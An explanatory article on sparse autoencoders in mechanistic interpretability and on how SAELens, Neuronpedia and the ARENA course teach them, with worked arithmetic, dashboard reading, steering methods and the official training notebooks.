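# How SAELens and Neuronpedia are used to teach sparse autoencoder research

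## Sparse autoencoders and the tools for studying them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a larger one as a combination of a few learned patterns. Researchers use SAEs mainly on language models, to find out what a model represents at a given point in a text. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs. Much of the free teaching material on SAEs uses SAELens, a Python library, and Neuronpedia, a website. ARENA, a course for people entering AI safety, includes exercises that use both.

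### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in each layer it computes long vectors of numbers, called activations, for each token. Collecting the texts on which a single neuron's value is high often doesn't reveal what the neuron represents, because the texts have nothing in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server).

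One likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in Korean. Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, meaning its own combination of neurons, and each neuron takes part in many features. The directions can't all be at right angles, so a reading along one picks up some of the others, which is called interference. In a plane, for example, only two directions can be at right angles, and a third must overlap with at least one of them. Interference does little harm when few features are present at once, which is the normal case in text. Hardly any passage is Korean, a citation and an HTTP request at the same time. This sparsity also helps researchers recover the features from the neurons, because a long list of numbers can be recovered from a short one if nearly all the numbers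 on the long list are zero, though not in general.

Bricken and colleagues tried training a model without superposition, but its neurons still had mixed meanings. In their example, a model has four equally likely inputs, A to D, each with its own correct next token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict A's next token with certainty but must split its probability evenly among three tokens for the other inputs, giving an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, giving a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the second arrangement because its loss is lower. The researchers therefore left the model unchanged and used an SAE to decompose its activations after training.

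### What the network computes

An SAE takes the activation vector for one token, encodes it, and then tries to rebuild it from the code:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

- x is the activation vector, a list of n numbers.
- z is the code, a list of m numbers, usually with m much larger than n. Each position in z belongs to one latent, the SAE's learned unit, and the number there is that latent's activation.
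- W_enc, the encoder, is a table of m rows and n columns. Row i is the pattern that latent i responds to.
- b_enc is a list of m numbers that makes each latent easier or harder to set off.
- ReLU turns every negative number into zero and leaves the others as they are.
- W_dec, the decoder, has n rows and m columns. Column i is the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction.
- b_dec is a list of n numbers, a constant offset that the SAE subtracts before encoding and adds back at the end.
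- x̂ is the reconstruction of x.

So the reconstruction is a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of directions, with most of the weights at zero. Training adjusts both tables and both offsets to make this loss small over many millions of tokens:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the latent activations times λ, a positive number that the researcher chooses. Papers such as *Latent Terms* (2026) write the sum as the L1 norm of z, which is equal because no entry of z is negative. By convention, each decoder column has length one. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without making the activations sparser, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder columns to match.

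Nothing in the loss refers to meaning. Researchers find out what a latent responds to only after training, by looking.

### An example by hand

Take an activation of two numbers, x = (0, 3), and an SAE with three latents. Let b_dec be (1, 1) and let every entry of b_enc be −0.2. To keep the arithmetic short, each latent has the same numbers in its encoder row and its decoder column, which real SAEs need not have. Subtracting b_dec from x leaves (−1, 2), and the encoder does the rest:

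| Latent | Encoder row and decoder direction | Product with (−1, 2) | After adding −0.2 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.0 | −1.2 | 0 |

The code is z = (0, 2, 0). The decoder multiplies latent 2's direction by 2, which gives (−1.2, 1.6), and adds back (1, 1), so x̂ = (−0.2, 2.6). The differences from x are 0.2 and 0.4, and the squared error is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. With λ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, so the loss is 0.20 + 1.0 = 1.20.

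The code (0.5, 2.5, 0) reconstructs x exactly, since 0.5 × (1, 0) + 2.5 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1, 2). It uses two latents with a total activation of 3, so its loss is 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.50, which is higher than the rough code's. At λ = 0.1, the exact code has the lower loss, 0.30 compared with 0.40. The two tie at λ = 0.2. The choice of λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a sparser code, and no value is inherently correct.

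The penalty also makes activations slightly too weak, because it depends on their size and not on how many latents are on. With latent 2 alone, the closest fit to x has an activation of 2.2 and an error of 0.16. At λ = 0.5 its loss is 1.26, higher than the 1.20 above for a slightly weaker activation. Some newer designs avoid this kind of penalty. Top-k SAEs, for example, keep a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token and set the rest to zero.

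### From three latents to 24,576

Many tutorials use a set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers have studied more than almost any other. Bloom (2024) published twelve of these SAEs, one per layer, in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Each SAE takes its input from the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. In GPT-2 Small this vector has 768 numbers. Each SAE has 32 times as many latents, so z has 24,576 entries.

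Neuronpedia lists the set's layer 6 SAE as 6-RES-JB, which stands for layer 6, residual stream, Joseph Bloom. The *6-RES-JB* page gives its hook point as blocks.6.hook_resid_pre. A hook point is a named place in a model where code can read or change the activations, and this one is in the residual stream just before layer 6. An SAE is meaningful only when applied to activations from the hook point it was trained on.

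The naming scheme comes from TransformerLens, a Python library that Neel Nanda created and that Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson maintain. It loads open language models and lets users save any internal activation, and edit or replace activations while the model runs. Nanda wrote it after leaving Anthropic because he was frustrated that independent researchers had plenty of software for running and training models but very little for examining their internals. TransformerLens once included code for attaching SAEs to a model, but its developers removed it in version 2.0, and SAELens took over that function.

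Bloom reports that about 50 latents in the layer 6 SAE, or 0.2% of the total, fire on an average token. This count is called L0. The reconstructions capture 93.9% of the variance in the activations. To test whether the missing part matters, Bloom replaced the original vector with the reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. The model's loss rose from about 3.3 to 3.44, and to 3.57 at the last layer, so the SAE misses something the model uses. Bloom compared this to DNA sequencing. If bacteria could not live on the DNA your machine had read out, you would not be sure the machine worked.

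Newcomers will notice differences between the layers. Average L0 rises from 12 at layer 0 to 71 at layer 9, which may be partly due to the loss rather than the model. Bloom used the same λ throughout, but activations are larger in later layers. Doubling every number in an example like the one above doubles the penalty but quadruples the error, so the same λ encourages sparsity less in later layers, as Georg Lang pointed out to Bloom. In the layer 0 SAE, a fifth of the latents are dead, meaning they never fire, so anyone who picks latents there at random will find some with no activating examples.

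### Latents and features

The glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) treats a latent as part of the SAE rather than part of the data. Each latent consists of a row of the encoder and a column of the decoder. A feature is a property of the input that the language model represents, whether or not anyone has trained an SAE on the model. Researchers need to test whether a given latent matches a feature, and calling latents "features" makes it easy to forget to do so.

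Many texts call an SAE's units "features", but terminology varies, so a learner who moves between texts has to translate. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* guide describes each feature as a "thing that the model knows". *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) uses "feature" for the SAE's unit and "concept" for the idea behind it. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), an illustrated introduction from Google, uses "the latent" for the whole vector z.

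The gap between latents and features can be measured. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe how a latent for mathematics in a small SAE tends to split into latents for algebra, geometry and so on in a larger one. The language model is the same, so the number of mathematics latents depends at least partly on the SAE size the researcher chose. The paper also reports absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on some inputs it should fire on because a more specific latent has taken over its role there. Anyone who uses the general latent to detect its feature will miss those inputs.

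Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether latents combine the way concepts do. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents that fire on "shovel" should still fire when "yellow" comes before it, along with some new ones for the colour. Sufficiently wide SAEs behaved roughly like this on artificial data with known features, but SAEs on real language models did not. The team put up to five adjectives before each of 200 nouns and recorded which latents were active on the noun itself. Latents that had fired on the bare noun stopped firing as adjectives were added, far more than the small change in meaning would suggest. The measure counts a barely active latent the same as a strongly active one, so some of the lost latents may have mattered little. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat the list of active latents as a list of the concepts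 the model is representing.

### SAELens, Neuronpedia and ARENA

SAELens is a free Python library for training SAEs and loading those trained by others. It grew out of the training code that Joseph Bloom released with the GPT-2 Small SAEs. Its documentation credits Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin. When a user gives the name of a published SAE, the library downloads the weights and provides encode and decode functions that carry out the two equations above. SAELens has special support for TransformerLens, but the functions accept activations from any source as long as the vectors have the right length.

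Neuronpedia, run by Johnny Lin, is a website where anyone can look up latents without installing software or renting a graphics processor. Lin (2025) writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that it began in the summer of 2023 as a reference work for GPT-2 Small's neurons. For a while it was a pixel-art game in which players wrote explanations of what neurons respond to. They submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's own. In early 2024, under Bloom's direction, the site dropped the game and turned to serving researchers. Each latent now has a page, called a feature dashboard, that shows statistics and the texts that activate it most. By March 2025, when Lin made the code public, the database covered more than 60 million latents and similar units from 11 models. The site has since expanded well beyond SAEs, and Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also lists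 tools for studying attention heads and for tracing the steps a model takes towards an output. Neuronpedia and SAELens raise money together under the name Decode, a project hosted at Ashgro Inc.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp of four to five weeks that teaches machine learning engineering to people who want to work on AI safety. Its organisers scheduled the ninth run for October and November 2026 at LISA, a shared office for AI safety groups in London. The course materials are free online, so many more people can use them than can attend. Callum McDougall wrote the SAE exercises and, in *Intro to superposition and sparse autoencoders* (2024), recommends them to readers outside the course as a self-contained introduction. The exercises open with an optional part on superposition in toy models. The next part, by far the longest, introduces SAELens and Neuronpedia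 and shows how to run SAEs alongside TransformerLens models. In early 2026 the course split the exercises into two sets, one on single SAEs and the other on the connections between latents (*New ARENA material*, 2026).

SAELens and Neuronpedia use the same index for each latent, so a learner can find a latent with the library and look it up on the website. Suppose a learner runs a sentence through GPT-2 Small with TransformerLens and saves the 768 activations of one token at blocks.6.hook_resid_pre. SAELens turns these into 24,576 latent activations, of which perhaps fifty are above zero. If the largest is at position 4,021, the learner can select GPT-2 Small and 6-RES-JB on Neuronpedia, enter 4,021, and read the texts that activated that latent most strongly.

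## Neuronpedia's guides and beginner demo

Neuronpedia runs language models and SAEs on its own servers, so newcomers can look up latents and test them in a browser. Someone who has a latent's index, such as 4,021 in the example above, can go straight to its dashboard, while everyone else has to search. Both routes are easier for learners who know how the site names things.

### Finding a latent

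Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* guide gives an SAE's full name as the model followed by a label like 6-RES-JB, so Bloom's layer 4 SAE is GPT2-SMALL@4-RES-JB. Bloom's twelve SAEs, which use the same method at the same kind of hook point in different layers, make up an "SAE Set" named RES-JB. An "SAE Release" is everything a research group publishes together, usually with a paper, and can include several sets.

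Adding an index picks out one latent, so GPT2-SMALL@4-RES-JB:2580 is latent 2580 of that SAE. Its web address ends with the same three parts, gpt2-small/4-res-jb/2580. An index applies only within its own SAE, so latent 2580 at layer 6 is a different unit. Latents with adjacent indices, such as 2580 and 2581 at layer 4, are no more closely related than any other pair. For use in code, Neuronpedia provides each dashboard's contents as JSON, a plain-text data format, at the same address with /api/feature/ inserted after the domain name.

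Learners can search for latents in several ways. A search by explanation finds latents whose written descriptions are close in meaning to the query, so it misses any latent with a bad description. A search by inference runs the learner's own text through the model and lists the latents that fired most strongly. An older Neuronpedia guide uses the text "Great Expectations" as an example. Sorting the results by the token "Great" brings up a latent that fires on that word, and ticking layers 2 and 4 limits the list to the SAEs for those layers. In April 2025, Neuronpedia added a search that finds the top latents for each token of a text.

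### Reading a dashboard

The dashboard for latent 2580 has the panels that a learner will meet on most others.

**Top activations** are the passages in which the latent fired most strongly. Neuronpedia found them by running 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens in all, through GPT-2 Small. The prompts came from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

**Activation density** is the share of tokens on which the latent fires at all. For latent 2580 it is 0.017%, or about one token in 5,900. That is low even for an SAE, since the average latent in Bloom's layer 6 SAE fires on 0.2% of tokens. A density of zero would mean the latent is dead.

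**Positive and negative logits.** A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The panel lists the tokens whose scores the latent's direction raises or lowers most. The SAELens notebooks show how to compute these lists. The top positive tokens for latent 2580 are "displays" (1.11), "Thumbnails" (0.96) and "display" (0.93). Four of the ten positive tokens are forms of "display", because GPT-2 has separate tokens for a word with and without a capital letter or a space before it. The rest include "exhibits", "prominently", "Pixel" and fragments such as "igators". The negative tokens, such as "trak", "istani" and "lake", have no obvious theme.

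**Explanations** are short descriptions of the latent. They usually come from a language model, but users can add their own and vote on them. Some have a score out of 100.

**Test box.** The learner types any text and sees how strongly the latent fires on it.

The dashboard also lists the latents with the most similar directions, which helps users find the pieces of a feature that the SAE has split. Users can comment on a latent, bookmark it or add it to a list with a description of its own. A teacher can use a list to give a class twenty latents to investigate.

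### Two explanations for latent 2580

Latent 2580 has two automatic explanations. GPT-3.5 Turbo described it as "mentions of public exhibitions or showcases", and GPT-4o mini as "instances of the word 'display' and its variations". The first describes a subject and the second a word. They agree on a sentence about a statue on display in a museum, so that sentence can't decide between them. A learner needs sentences on which they disagree:

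| Test sentence | Word to check | If the latent responds to exhibitions | If it responds to the word "display" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opened an exhibition | exhibition | fires | zero |
| My laptop has a cracked display | display | zero | fires |
| At the gallery, her early work is on display | display | fires | fires |
| The museum closed early | museum | zero | zero |

Both explanations could be wrong. If the latent fires on "exhibition" and on the laptop's display, it may respond to something broader, such as showing things to a viewer, which is plausible because it promotes the token "exhibits". If it fires only in the gallery sentence, it may respond to the phrase "on display". Any activation on "museum" would suggest that it responds to places rather than to showing. The size of the activation matters too, since a latent that reaches 10 on one word and 0.5 on another responds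 much more strongly to the first.

Word order also matters. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations at a word can't reflect anything that comes later. In "The display at the museum", "museum" comes after "display", so the sentence can't show whether a museum setting changes the activations at "display". The setting has to come first, as in the gallery sentence.

The positive logits favour the word "display", but they are weak evidence for either explanation. They show what the latent makes the model more likely to write next, while both explanations describe what activates it. Eight of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers also come after this hook point and can change the latent's effect on the output.

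### Why the strongest examples mislead

A density of 0.017% over 3.1 million tokens is about 530 activations. The top twenty passages would be less than 4% of these, selected by activation strength rather than at random. If the latent activated most strongly on museum notices, the panel could be full of passages about exhibitions even if most of the weaker activations were on text about computer screens.

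The choice of texts can also mislead. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites earlier work on an "interpretability illusion", in which a neuron seemed to have a different meaning depending on which dataset its examples came from. Latent 2580's examples come from web pages, and examples from software manuals might suggest a different meaning.

*Announcing Neuronpedia*, the 2024 launch post, treats live testing as a crucial part of checking whether a researcher has understood a latent. The latent's top-activating examples suggest an explanation. Testing a new sentence for which that explanation makes a definite prediction can show that the explanation is wrong.

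Automatic explanations have the same weakness, because the explaining model usually receives little more than the top examples. The launch post called the explanation method, which OpenAI had developed for neurons, imperfect but a useful start. A newer explaining model doesn't always give the narrower reading. For latent 15813 in the same SAE, GPT-3.5 Turbo's explanation on Neuronpedia is about words related to "steering", as in steering wheels and steering committees. GPT-4o mini, which gave the more literal explanation of latent 2580, described this one as terms for directing or controlling actions or processes. "She managed the project" would be a good test sentence, because it describes directing something without using a word related to "steering".

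Scoring explanations catches some errors. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which one language model writes an explanation from passages that activate a latent, and another uses that explanation to tell activating passages from non-activating ones. The strength of this test depends on which passages are used. Hardly any random web text mentions exhibitions or displays, so both explanations of latent 2580 could score well against random text, and only passages like the laptop sentence would distinguish between them.

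Newer methods give the explaining model more information. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* method shows it 24 tokens around each peak, the peak token and the ten most promoted tokens, which for latent 2580 would include all the forms of "display". The extra information doesn't always help. In one case on Neuronpedia, the peak tokens included "Lookout", "alan", "locked" and "DIAG", and the model searched the tokens that came next and the promoted words for a pattern it could sum up in a single short label. Such a latent may not have one. Learners can request a new explanation from the dashboard, choosing the method and the model, and compare it with the old one. Many explanations have no score, so the test box is the only way to check them.

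### The Gemma Scope demo

The guides explain the tools but don't set exercises. Beginners can find exercises in the interactive demo *Exploring Gemma Scope*, which Google DeepMind and Neuronpedia released in July 2024. Gemma Scope is a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, and the demo uses the smallest of these models, Gemma 2 2B. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) page introduces interpretability from scratch, starting from the idea that AI models are grown rather than designed. Technical details and caveats are in separate tips that the reader has to click on. This keeps the main text short, but a beginner can finish without reading any of the caveats.

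The learner first looks at which latents fire on a piece of text, then guesses what a latent responds to from the passages that activate it. This is the same skill as reading the top activations for latent 2580, and it works best when the learner settles on an answer before looking at the automatic explanation. The learner then searches for latents using new text, and finally steers the model by adding a latent's direction to the activations to change what the model writes.

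Google DeepMind released a second collection, for its Gemma 3 models, in December 2025. Neuronpedia's database for it covers more than 64 million latents across ten models. The new demo is about safety-relevant features in Gemma 3 27B-IT, the largest model in the series. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) page recommends the 2024 demo to newcomers to interpretability because it has more interactive material for beginners. Neuronpedia gave its readers the same advice in January 2026, although the model used in the 2024 demo is two years old.

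Google's illustrated introduction from October 2025 is a good companion to it. Hussein and colleagues have the reader click on an unlabelled unit, look at the examples that activate it and see how a language model turns them into a label. They then show a map of 16,384 Gemma Scope latents, with similar ones close together, and point out that many are about programming, probably because the training data contained a lot of code. The article ends with the Neuronpedia demo embedded in the page, so readers can steer a real model straight away. Hussein and colleagues suggest changing the steering strength to see what happens.

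### What the steering slider does

On Neuronpedia's steering page, the learner chooses a model, finds a latent by its explanation or index, and sets the steering strength with a slider. After each message, the page shows the normal reply on the left and the steered reply on the right. The replies can also differ by chance. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this variation because the model then always picks the most likely token.

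Neuronpedia's *Steering* guide describes three methods, and the strength means something different in each. For the activation x = (0, 3) from the example worked by hand earlier and the length-one direction (−0.6, 0.8), the amount of x along that direction is 0 × (−0.6) + 3 × 0.8 = 2.4.

| Method | Strength | New activation | Amount along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Additive | 5 | (−3, 7) | 7.4 |
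| Orthogonal Decomp | 5 | (−5.76, 10.68) | 12 |
| Projection Cap | 2 | (0.24, 2.68) | 2 |

Simple Additive, the default, adds 5 times the direction to x. Orthogonal Decomp multiplies the part of x along the direction by 5 and leaves the rest alone. Projection Cap only limits that part, here to 2. A strength of 0 therefore changes nothing under the default method but removes the direction from x under Orthogonal Decomp. The guide describes a negative strength as removing the feature, but under the default method only −2.4 would remove it exactly in this example. A strength of −5 would make the part of x along the direction negative.

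Hussein and colleagues describe another way to steer, which is to raise the latent's activation in the SAE's code, decode the code and replace the original activations with the reconstruction. The SAE's reconstruction error then also affects the model. Adding a direction to the original activations avoids this problem.

### How well steering works

A learner who makes a model talk about cats may conclude that SAEs are a good way to control models. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing SAEs with simpler methods on Gemma 2 models. A language model gave each steered reply three scores from 0 to 2, for including the target concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall rating is the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a reply that mentions cats in every sentence but ignores the instruction scores zero.

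Simply asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894 on average, compared with 0.239 for a method called DiffMean and 0.165 for SAEs. DiffMean takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. SAEs also did worse than DiffMean at detecting concepts in text, scoring 0.695 against 0.942 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The benchmark relied on Neuronpedia's automatic explanations to match latents with concepts, so a wrong explanation counted against the SAE even if the latent would have steered well towards a different concept.

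Jørgensen and Hansen tried better labels, using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by topic. They looked for latents that fired often in posts with a given tag and rarely in others, preferred those with a strong effect on the model's output, and tuned the steering strength separately for each one. On several forums, steering with these latents came close to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that *AxBench* had used for comparison, but prompting still did better. The selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels, so the choice of latent mattered as well as the wording of its label.

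Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products. If adding a latent's direction makes the model write about baseball, that is evidence for the label "baseball" that doesn't depend on a choice of example texts. But it is only evidence of how the latent affects the output, so the learner still needs the test box to find out what activates the latent.

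Neuronpedia now hosts the directions trained in *AxBench* as an alternative to SAEs, so learners can look at both on the same site.

### From a game to a set of tools

In 2023 newcomers learned to use Neuronpedia by playing its explanation game. Dashboards replaced the game when Bloom released the GPT-2 Small SAEs. Lin uploaded data for about the first 3,000 latents in each layer and added what he called the "Anthropic dashboard", with a layout borrowed from Anthropic's SAE research. The guides that followed were almost entirely about SAEs, with pages on naming them, searching them and reading their latents.

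According to its blog, *The Residual Stream*, Neuronpedia then added a tool for tracing circuits in June 2025, and tools for translating activations into plain English and for browsing attention heads in 2026. The site's original game was about neurons, and in November 2026 Neuronpedia released data on 8.6 million of them, with 1.3 million explanations from the community.

By late 2026, SAEs were one of nine entries in the table of tools that opens Neuronpedia's documentation, and newcomers started with a page called "Key Concepts". The older SAE guides still match the dashboards well, though some terms have changed. Users specify a "source" and an index in the steering guide, rather than an SAE and an index as in the older guides, because the units on the site no longer all come from SAEs.

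## The official SAELens notebooks

A Neuronpedia dashboard covers one latent. Comparing thousands of them takes code, and SAELens has a set of notebooks that teach it. They go back to Joseph Bloom's release of the GPT-2 Small SAEs in February 2024. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom suggested three projects for people who wanted to practise:

- Record latent activations on a lot of text and look for latents that fire together. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so a pair that survives training probably helps the reconstruction.
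- Look for latents in neighbouring layers that track the same thing. Twelve SAEs with about 25,000 latents each are likely to contain many near-duplicates.
- Find dashboards whose top examples mislead, and work out how to detect such cases automatically.

The release came with one tutorial and a codebase that Bloom called "pretty crazy". *SAELens Training*, an early documentation page by Bloom and Chanin (2024), listed three notebooks, on loading SAEs, the logit lens and training. SAELens now lists five, the last two on synthetic data. All are Colab notebooks, documents of text and Python code that open in a browser and run on Google's machines.

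### Loading and analysing a pretrained SAE

The learner loads an SAE by calling `SAE.from_pretrained` with the names of a release and an SAE within it. For Bloom's layer 6 SAE, these are `gpt2-small-res-jb` and `blocks.6.hook_resid_pre`.

SAELens' *Usage Guide* covers the same ground as the first notebook, using Gemma 2 2B and a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents. The input has the shape (1, 128, 2304), meaning one text, 128 tokens and 2,304 activations per token. `encode` turns this into (1, 128, 16384), with one activation per latent for each token, and `decode` returns it to (1, 128, 2304). The guide's first example uses random numbers as input, which is enough to check the shapes, but the L0 and reconstruction error it prints don't measure how the SAE behaves on text.

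A later example runs "The capital of France is" through the model and prints the ten strongest latents on the last token, with their activations.

L0 is a useful check that an SAE is being run correctly. If it is far above the published value, the cause may be a mismatch between the SAE and the code around it. Bloom once loaded another researcher's SAE and got a very high L0 and bad reconstructions. Bloom's code subtracted the decoder bias before encoding, and cancelling out that subtraction gave reasonable results. SAELens now has a setting, `apply_b_dec_to_input`, that records whether to subtract the bias.

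Two other mismatches are easy to make:

- TransformerLens processes a model's weights by default when loading it, which changes the activations. Most SAEs come from unprocessed models, so the guide recommends `from_pretrained_no_processing`.
- Hugging Face's Transformers library, another way to run the model, counts the embeddings as the first entry in its list of hidden states. As daMS2005 notes in *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, the output of layer 31 is therefore entry 32.

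### Running the model with the SAE inside

`HookedSAETransformer` is a version of the TransformerLens model class that can insert an SAE into the forward pass, the computation from input text to output scores. At the SAE's hook point, the model's activations go into the SAE, and the later layers receive the reconstruction instead of the original activations. `run_with_saes` does this for a single run. `add_sae` leaves the SAE in place until the learner calls `reset_saes`, and a learner who forgets that call can easily spoil the next experiment.

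A learner can also save or change the latent activations during a run. The guide's example sets latent 1000 to zero on every token, which is called ablation. If the output changes, the latent was contributing to it.

The SAE's reconstruction error complicates the comparison, because splicing in the SAE changes the output even when the learner leaves every latent alone. SAELens can correct for this by adding the error back after decoding. In the example worked by hand earlier, x was (0, 3), the reconstruction was (−0.2, 2.6) and latent 2 had an activation of 2. The error is therefore (0.2, 0.4), and the later layers receive:

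| | Latent 2 left on | Latent 2 set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Without the error term | (−0.2, 2.6) | (1, 1) |
| With the error term | (0, 3) | (1.2, 1.4) |

In both rows, ablation removes the same vector, (−1.2, 1.6). Only the second row starts from the model's real activation, so any change in the output there comes from latent 2 alone.

`HookedSAETransformer` doesn't support some newer models, including Gemma 3. For these, SAELens has a second class, `SAETransformerBridge`, which works in much the same way but is still in beta.

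### The logit lens

The second notebook uses the logit lens to compute the lists of promoted and suppressed tokens that Neuronpedia shows on each dashboard. A language model ends with an unembedding matrix, which holds one direction for each token in its vocabulary. The model scores a token by taking the dot product of the final activations and that token's direction. The logit lens does the same with a latent's decoder direction in place of the final activations, ignoring any computation between the latent and the output.

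In GPT-2 Small, this means multiplying 768 numbers by a matrix for about 50,000 tokens. Here is the same calculation with two numbers, four made-up token directions and the latent direction (−0.6, 0.8):

| Token | Token's direction | Product with (−0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| display | (−0.5, 1.0) | 1.10 |
| shows | (0, 1.0) | 0.80 |
| the | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 |
| lake | (1.0, 0.2) | −0.44 |

At an activation of 1, the latent raises the scores of "display" and "shows", lowers the score of "lake" and doesn't change the score of "the". At an activation of 2, these effects double, and the score of "display" rises by 2.2. Because probabilities depend exponentially on scores, "display" becomes about three times as likely relative to "the" at an activation of 1, and nine times as likely at 2. In a real model, a normalisation step before the unembedding also rescales the result.

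The notebook shares its name and method with *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (2024), a study of Bloom's layer 8 SAE that covered the scores for the whole vocabulary as well as the top ten tokens. For a typical latent, the scores form a bell curve with a few related tokens far to the right. The exceptions include latents that split the vocabulary in two, often according to whether a token starts with a space or a capital letter.

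The top ten can therefore give the wrong impression. From its dashboard, latent 89 seems to promote tokens made of a space and two capital letters, but the full distribution shows that it promotes all-caps tokens of any length. To find such patterns, the study used a statistical test from genetics that checks whether a latent promotes or suppresses a chosen set of tokens as a group. The test depends on accurate sets. Latent 5382 promotes verbs ending in "-ing", but the software that compiled the verb list had included "Viking", "Ring" and "String", which the latent did not promote.

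The method measures only a latent's direct effect on the output, so a latent whose role is to pass information to later layers may produce a meaningless list. Learners can expect readable lists for only some latents.

### Training an SAE

The third notebook trains an SAE on a one-layer model of 21 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* reproduces a sample run from it. The main settings are:

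- **Where to read activations:** `blocks.0.hook_mlp_out`, the output of the model's only MLP, a block of neurons. It gives 1,024 numbers per token.
- **Number of latents:** 16,384, or 16 times the input size.
- **Amount of data:** 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens each, about 123 million tokens.
- **Sparsity:** an L1 coefficient of 5, the λ in the SAE loss. It rises from zero over the first 1,500 steps, since a strong penalty at the start can kill latents before they have learned anything.
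- **Learning rate:** 0.00005, falling over the last fifth of the run.

The right λ depends on the scale of the activations and on how the code computes the error. Bloom used 0.00008 for GPT-2 Small. The sample run rescales the activations before they enter the SAE, which makes λ easier to reuse between layers.

During training, SAELens sends its measurements to Weights & Biases, a website that plots them. Bloom's SAEs give a sense of reasonable values:

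| Measure | Range across Bloom's twelve SAEs | Signs of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents per token (L0) | 12 to 71 | Still in the hundreds or thousands late in training |
| Explained variance | 91% to 99% | Low, or high only because some latents fire constantly |
| Dead latents | 0% to 20% | A large or growing share |
| Model's loss with the reconstruction | 3.32 to 3.57, from about 3.3 | A large rise over the original loss |

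None of these has a fixed pass mark. Nobody knows how many features a real model uses on an average token, so there is no known correct L0 to aim for. The loss is also hard to judge. One commenter on Bloom's post compared a 0.3 rise in loss to the difference between the Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 410 million parameters. Another replied that the comparison was only rough, because the texts and tokenizers differed.

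Bloom particularly emphasized a histogram of how often each latent fires. In a good SAE, most latents fire on between one token in 100,000 and one in 1,000. Latents that fire on more than one token in 100 are usually hard to interpret, though they improve reconstruction a great deal. Some of Bloom's earlier SAEs had good summary statistics because of such latents.

Sample size matters when counting dead latents. A reader who tried to reproduce Bloom's numbers used 8,192 tokens and found slightly fewer live latents than Bloom did. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 has a 44% chance of not firing in a sample that small, and many live latents would therefore be counted as dead.

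The notebook's SAE uses the standard L1 design, which SAELens now labels a "legacy" architecture but still recommends for understanding the method. For serious use, the documentation recommends three others. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold and sets any activation below it to zero. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents per token across a batch, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. Matryoshka SAEs also require the first few thousand latents to reconstruct the input reasonably well without the rest, which pushes general features into the low-numbered latents and reduces absorption.

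### Synthetic data

Learners can't be sure that even a well-trained SAE's latents match the model's features, because nobody has a list of those features. The fourth notebook, *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, avoids this problem by using made-up features. It defines 16 of them, each with its own direction in a 32-dimensional space. Each feature has a 25% chance of being active in a given sample, so four are active on average. The code adds the active features' directions, scaled by their strengths, to make an artificial activation vector. An SAE with 16 latents then trains on these vectors, which takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor.

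The learner can now compare the SAE's latents with the true features. The main score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), is the average similarity between the directions of latents and features after each latent is paired with a different feature to maximize the total similarity. A score of 1 means the SAE has recovered every direction. A heatmap plots each latent against each feature, and if training went well, it has one bright cell in every row and column. The evaluation also reports shrinkage, the size of the reconstructions relative to the inputs. With an L1 penalty, this ratio should be below 1, for the reason given earlier.

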